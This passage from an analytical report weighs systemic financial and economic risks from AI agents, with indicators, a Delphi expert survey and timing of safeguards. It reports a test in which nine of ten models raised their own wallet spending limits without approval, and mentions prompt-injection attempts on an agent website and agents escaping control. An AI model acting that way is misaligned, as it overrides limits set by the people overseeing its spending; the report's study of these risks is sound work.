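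The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, is most concerned about cyberattacks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, has urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models. Bailey warned that increasingly autonomous systems could exploit security weaknesses and spread disruption through the international financial system, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. This warning is more directly about agents than the warnings about debt are, but the danger comes more from attackers' agents, or agents that have escaped control, than from those that banks and their customers choose to use.

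Other authorities are still gathering views. The American Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the country's main financial regulators, has held a series of roundtables with private firms. The Federal Reserve's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) describes one of these roundtables as covering cybersecurity and risk management. Most participants at a Canadian workshop in 2025 agreed that, without suitable precautions, AI could increase risks to financial stability, according to OSFI, the country's banking supervisor.

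These statements show that officials consider the risk worth supervising, but they don't measure how large the risk is. Regulators also have an incentive to warn early, because people will blame them for missing a crisis but soon forget a false alarm.

### Present and anticipated exposure

Much of what officials fear has not happened yet. The table separates what already exists from what they expect.

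| Concern | Exposure in late 2026 | What officials anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank runs | Agents try to act in some retail accounts; nobody has published how many | Similar agents withdraw many customers' deposits within minutes |
| Herd selling | Algorithms handle most share trading, but generative AI rarely trades by itself | Traders using a few similar models all sell at once |
| Collusion | Trading programs collude in simulations | Real trading programs collude or manipulate prices |
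| Cyberattacks | Attackers already use AI tools in several sectors | An attack spreads disruption between financial institutions |

Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Most of these programs differ greatly from agents that run on language models. Barr said that, as far as he knew, generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Traders expect agents to take over only in the distant future, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). The traders mention the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, but they may not be the best judges because their jobs are at stake.

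Agents make many payments, but most are tiny. BTC-ECHO cites a count of more than 138 million transactions by AI systems through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Most were small purchases of computing power or access to AI models. Even with the rapid growth in published payment tools, payments this small pose little danger to a bank, and counting them is little help in estimating how many deposits agents could move.

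### Do existing safeguards suffice?

The case against alarm is strongest for ordinary savers. In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will move all consumers' deposits out of their banks soon. Most households have no uninsured deposits to protect, and people who have ignored better interest rates for ten years may not set up an agent. Banks can also block agents they can't identify and delay unusually large transfers.

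But a bank can fail long before all its deposits leave, as the example with $10 billion in cash shows. Companies' deposits are also more likely to cause trouble than households', because they are often far above the insurance limit and finance departments have a stronger reason to automate cash management than households do. More than nine-tenths of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so a fairly small number of business customers could cause it to fail.

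Spending limits could reduce the danger if agents can't change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from Circle, a company that issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. BTC-ECHO reports that nine of the models could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval. The test covered only one company's wallets, and an ordinary bank can keep its limits on its own systems, where an agent can't change them. The result still supports Barr's argument that banks need controls that don't depend on an agent following instructions.

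Share markets have better protection because exchanges can halt trading automatically. Anand and colleagues recommend considering the same tool for funds. Halts are harder to apply to banks. Investors can usually wait an hour to sell a share, but a company that can't withdraw its deposits may be unable to pay its staff, and suspending withdrawals can frighten the bank's remaining customers. A short delay on very large transfers would do less harm, though agents that knew about it might try to withdraw money even earlier.

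A central bank can protect a sound bank from a run of any speed by lending to it, provided the money arrives in time. Silicon Valley Bank had assets it could have pledged for a larger loan from the Federal Reserve, but it couldn't transfer them quickly enough. Banks can arrange these transfers in advance and test them regularly. That would help in any fast run, even one without agents, so regulators can justify requiring it before they know how many depositors will use agents.

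## How can one tell when the risk has become practical?

Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, but companies and regulators could count several things that make a large failure possible. The table lists five. Nobody keeps a complete, regularly updated count of any of them, so for now the table is mainly a guide to what data is worth collecting.

| Indicator | Latest known value | Who could collect it | Change that would matter |
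|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions that nobody supervises | No combined figure; 0.8% of Anthropic's sampled tool calls appeared irreversible | Providers of models and agent software | The daily number rises, above all for payments |
| Dealings with other organisations' agents | None | Marketplaces and payment companies | Agents on both sides start making binding deals |
| Dependence on a few models | None for agents in essential services | Regulators of each industry | One model comes to run most of the agents in a service |
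| Time to detect and stop a failure | Up to three days in one 2026 incident, several months in another | Organisations that run agents | Failures spread faster than people can stop them |
| Near misses | 35.6% of the leaders in one poll had caught one | An independent reporting body | More of them end well only through luck |

### Why a stable percentage can mislead

The number of irreversible actions matters more than their share of tool calls. At a billion tool calls a day, a share of 0.8% means 8 million irreversible actions a day. If the volume grows tenfold and the share stays the same, the number rises to 80 million, an increase the percentage alone would not show. The share would have to fall to 0.08% to keep the number at 8 million. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, which makes such growth plausible, although actions may not increase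 as fast as tokens.

Unsupervised actions could rise even faster, because the time people have to check them doesn't grow with the number of agents. Suppose staff check 73% of the 8 million irreversible actions taken each day, leaving about 2.2 million unchecked. If the volume grows tenfold and staff can still check only 5.8 million a day, about 74 million go unchecked, 34 times as many as before. Automated checks could fill part of the gap, but providers should report them separately from human checks because the two fail in different ways.

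Providers should also separate payments, deletions and contracts from emails. Otherwise a million harmless newsletters would hide a doubling in large bank transfers.

### When agents deal with strangers

The best guide to the second indicator is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the country's industry department. The report classifies groups of agents by the rules they all share, because those rules determine who can step in when something goes wrong.

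Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as when an insurer's agents process a claim from start to finish. Under *federated governance*, agents from several organisations follow rules that all the organisations have accepted, such as those of an online marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents, but the marketplace can set message formats and record what passes between them. In *open environments*, such as the public internet, no authority covers all the agents, and each organisation must treat unknown agents as untrustworthy.

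An organisation may not need better agents to start using them in a new setting; it only has to decide to do so. Exposure could therefore rise quickly even if AI models stopped improving.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. A company can cancel a meeting that its agent booked internally, but if the agent orders goods from a supplier or sends it customer data, the company needs the supplier's cooperation or has to rely on a contract or a court. Reid and colleagues point out that these remedies can move only as fast as the people or legal processes involved. The buyer's records may also make an order look reversible when it is not.

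In mid-2026 most agents had not reached this stage. Reid and colleagues consulted organisations including marketplaces, insurers and start-ups that supply agents, and found that companies rarely connected agents deliberately. The main exception was coding agents that hand parts of a job to helpers. Agents that deal with customers mostly followed fixed procedures, often with only one active at a time. This is consistent with McKinsey's finding that 40% of large organisations are scaling agents, because a company can run thousands of agents that never deal with each other. The findings also suggest that *R*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is still low between companies in most kinds of work. But there were few consultations, and banks and insurers may be more cautious than other firms.

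There are early signs of change. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL and Ryder, although still mostly with human carriers. Consumers' agents have started to use companies' customer services. Agents also increasingly rely on tools that other agents helped to write, which they reach through programs called MCP servers. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to British research that Reid and colleagues cite. The figure doesn't measure how many of the tools are unsupervised, since a person may have checked them.

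Marketplaces and payment companies are best placed to count dealings between agents because they can see both sides. In freight, the change to watch for is carriers getting their own negotiating agents, because prices and bookings could then change faster than staff on either side could follow.

### Shared models, slow responses and near misses

A simple measure of dependence on a few models is the chance that two agents picked at random run on the same model. If three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents in a market, the chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. With ten equally popular models, it would be 10%. Economists measure market concentration the same way.

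No single company can work out how many others rely on the same model, because it usually can't see which models its partners use. A banking regulator could ask every large bank which models it uses and publish only the totals. Those totals would still understate the danger, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many mistakes. Regulators could partly correct for this by giving the leading models the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

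The time it takes to stop a failure means little unless one also knows how fast the failure spreads. An hour's delay matters far more when failures double every ten minutes than when they double once a day. A company can plant a harmless fault and time how long staff take to find and remove it. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents interact run joint exercises in which testers compromise one agent and see how far the problem spreads, which tests of single agents can't show.

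Near misses are the hardest indicator to interpret. The 35.6% comes from the poll for Cequence Security, and a rising count may only mean that people report more. The reason each incident ended well is more informative. In the British government's test in July, for example, human vigilance averted harm. If automatic limits stop a growing share of near misses, safeguards are probably improving even if the total rises. Attempted attacks should be counted separately. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, the website for agents, that found 506 attempts to plant hidden instructions within 72 hours, but that total doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

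The right threshold for these indicators depends on how much failure a particular service can absorb, so a regulator can set one for a single service but not for the whole economy. If a bank has $10 billion in ready cash, for example, its supervisor has good reason to act once similar agents could withdraw more than that before a central bank loan arrives, whatever the national adoption rate.

### What 272 experts expected

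Expert judgement can help where measurements are missing. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts assessed 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030, but rated the severity only of those they knew about. One of the 24 was multi-agent risks, defined to cover conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, and 109 experts reported expertise in them.

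For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that no one added further safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective measures.

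Without further safeguards, the five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them. With safeguards, the experts' average estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Those five did not include multi-agent risks either, so the average estimate for a multi-agent catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, equivalent to about 1–2% a year.

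That is high for a kind of event that has never happened. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says that people would not tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe in nuclear power or aviation. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

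The estimates for different risks can't be added together, because the same disaster could count under several headings. They also don't give a date for systemic risk, since a payment network could fail for a week without causing $100 billion in losses. The experts gave their final answers eight months before Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered the results in July, so they could not have considered the news of the attack on Hugging Face, which broke a week before the article.

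Across the study, experts disagreed about severity mainly over how likely the very worst outcomes were. In their comments on multi-agent risks, they also disagreed about what kind of danger this is. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves, and thought that transparency and controls on individual systems could deal with much of the problem. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

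They also disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues note that more evidence wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how one thinks liability should be shared.

### When preparation has to start

Safeguards take time to build, so waiting for clear danger can mean waiting too long. The basic rule is

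latest starting date = expected danger date − time needed to build safeguards

If agents are likely to become a systemic danger in January 2030 and safeguards take three years, work has to start in January 2027, less than a month from now. But the 2030 date is only a guess. If the danger is as likely to come earlier as later, work that starts in January 2027 has a 50% chance of finishing too late.

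How much of that chance to accept depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *E* be the cost of having safeguards a year before anyone needs them, and *L* the cost of going without them for a year once the danger has arrived. Putting off completion by a short time saves money if the danger is still to come and loses money if it is already here. The two balance when the chance that the danger has arrived is

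*E* / (*E* + *L*)

The table applies this to an invented forecast in which the chance that the danger has arrived is 10% by January 2028, 25% by 2029, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2032.

| Cost of a late year compared with an early one | Acceptable chance of being late | Safeguards ready by January | Work starts in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times | 10% | 2028 | 2025 |
| Three times | 25% | 2029 | 2026 |
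| Equal | 50% | 2030 | 2027 |
| One-third | 75% | 2032 | 2029 |

The same forecast gives starting dates four years apart, and two of them have already passed. If the right starting date has passed, the remaining options are to build safeguards faster or to start with the ones that take the least time.

Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion a year to run, and the danger, once it arrives, brings a 10% chance each year of a $100 billion crisis. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. If the safeguards would prevent every crisis, each year of delay after the danger arrives costs a net $9 billion, because going without them saves $1 billion (first row of the table). If they would prevent only 40% of crises, each year of delay costs $3 billion (second row). If they would prevent only 10%, they would just pay for themselves. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about when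 to act because they disagree about how well early safeguards would work.

Some safeguards take longer to build than others. After the flash crash, American regulators approved trading pauses for individual shares within about a month, because exchanges could already halt trading. A single company can likewise limit its own agents' spending quickly. A marketplace has to get its members to agree, and nobody can impose a standard on the open internet. Safeguards for open environments will probably take longest, so work on them would have to start first, even though few companies' agents operate there yet.

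Waiting also lets people learn more about the danger, a benefit the formula leaves out. This is a good reason to postpone expensive measures that are hard to reverse, but not to postpone collecting the indicators.

### Standards first or resilience first

People who want to act early worry mainly that companies will come to depend on systems that are hard to change. Suppose ten thousand companies connect their agents through a system that doesn't record who owns each agent. Adding that information later would mean changing all ten thousand connections, and companies that benefit from anonymity would resist. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that informal habits among agents become hard to change once enough agents follow them.

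MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi researchers' summary, also argues that a developer who slows down to work on safety bears the full burden, while everyone shares the benefit. The researchers therefore consider voluntary action insufficient and call for enforceable rules, with international coordination on risks that cross borders.

Many of the proposals depend on identifying agents. Reid and colleagues describe systems that would tie each agent to the person responsible for it. A bank could then tell whether a hundred withdrawal requests came from a hundred customers or from one person with a hundred agents. Identification would also support reputation records, which are useless if an agent that cheats can return under a new name. A stricter version would allow each person only one basic credential, and all their agents' identities would come from it.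 Websites already try to limit people to one account by checking phone numbers or bank cards, but Reid and colleagues warn that such checks are hard to scale.

People can use an agent's identification to find out whom to contact when it misbehaves, but not to judge whether it is safe. Thieves can steal credentials, and a register that links people to everything their agents do would seriously threaten privacy. Banks could avoid much of that threat to privacy by identifying only the agents that ask to use customers' accounts, as Barr of the Federal Reserve has urged.

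Proposed monitoring methods would track what happens between agents. One would label each piece of information with its origin and keep the label as agents pass the information on. If a false invoice reached twenty companies, investigators could trace it to the first company. A more ambitious method would map which agents influence which others and look for dangerous combinations of abilities. According to Reid and colleagues, the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist. A marketplace could do it sooner because agents' messages already pass through its systems, but companies may not want it to read their negotiations.

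The case for waiting is that rules written before anyone has seen the harm will probably address the wrong problem. The circuit breakers that followed the crash of 1987, for example, didn't trigger in the flash crash. Rules for agents could more easily fail in this way because the technology changes faster. Reid and colleagues found that companies were still looking for workable uses of agents, so a detailed code written now for negotiations between companies' agents would regulate something that hardly exists. It could also favour large firms that can afford to comply.

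Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. Examples include spare capacity, tested backups and staff who can take over by hand. Like quick central bank loans, these measures are useful even if forecasts about agents are wrong.

But recovery has to be fast enough. Backups can restore a deleted database the next day, but they can't help a bank that runs out of cash in ten minutes. Resilience also depends on knowing what failed, which requires some of the records that supporters of early standards want. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting.

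The two sides therefore disagree more about rules of conduct than about records. Requiring banks to identify agents and large companies to report serious incidents would cost fairly little, and regulators could change the requirements later. Detailed rules on how agents may bargain with each other can wait until more companies use agents that way. The case for acting early is strongest for technical standards on the open internet, where a bad design would be hardest to replace and no regulator could order a quick repair.

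### Whether another danger comes first

Some experts would prepare first for misuse or a single badly behaved model, because they think these will do serious harm sooner than systemic failures among agents. The Delphi results partly support this view. Even with safeguards, the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 12% each for weapons and cyberattacks and for dangerous capabilities, compared with 5–10% for multi-agent risks. When all the panel's experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

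The record of 2026 points the same way for misuse, since criminals and spies already attack organisations with AI tools. The record is less clear for misalignment, in which AI systems act against their users' or designers' goals. The experts' estimate for misalignment with safeguards was 9%, within the range for multi-agent risks. Different experts rated each risk, so small gaps between the estimates mean little.

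The categories also overlap, because misalignment in one widely used model could cause correlated failures in thousands of companies' agents. One expert in the study thought the next five years were more likely to bring many specialised agents with small misalignments than a single, all-powerful system.

The order still affects which safeguards to build first. Registering agents does little against criminals, who won't register theirs. Quick ways to cut off a misbehaving agent, backups that agents can't reach and staff who have practised working without AI would help against all three dangers, and most organisations can start on these on their own.
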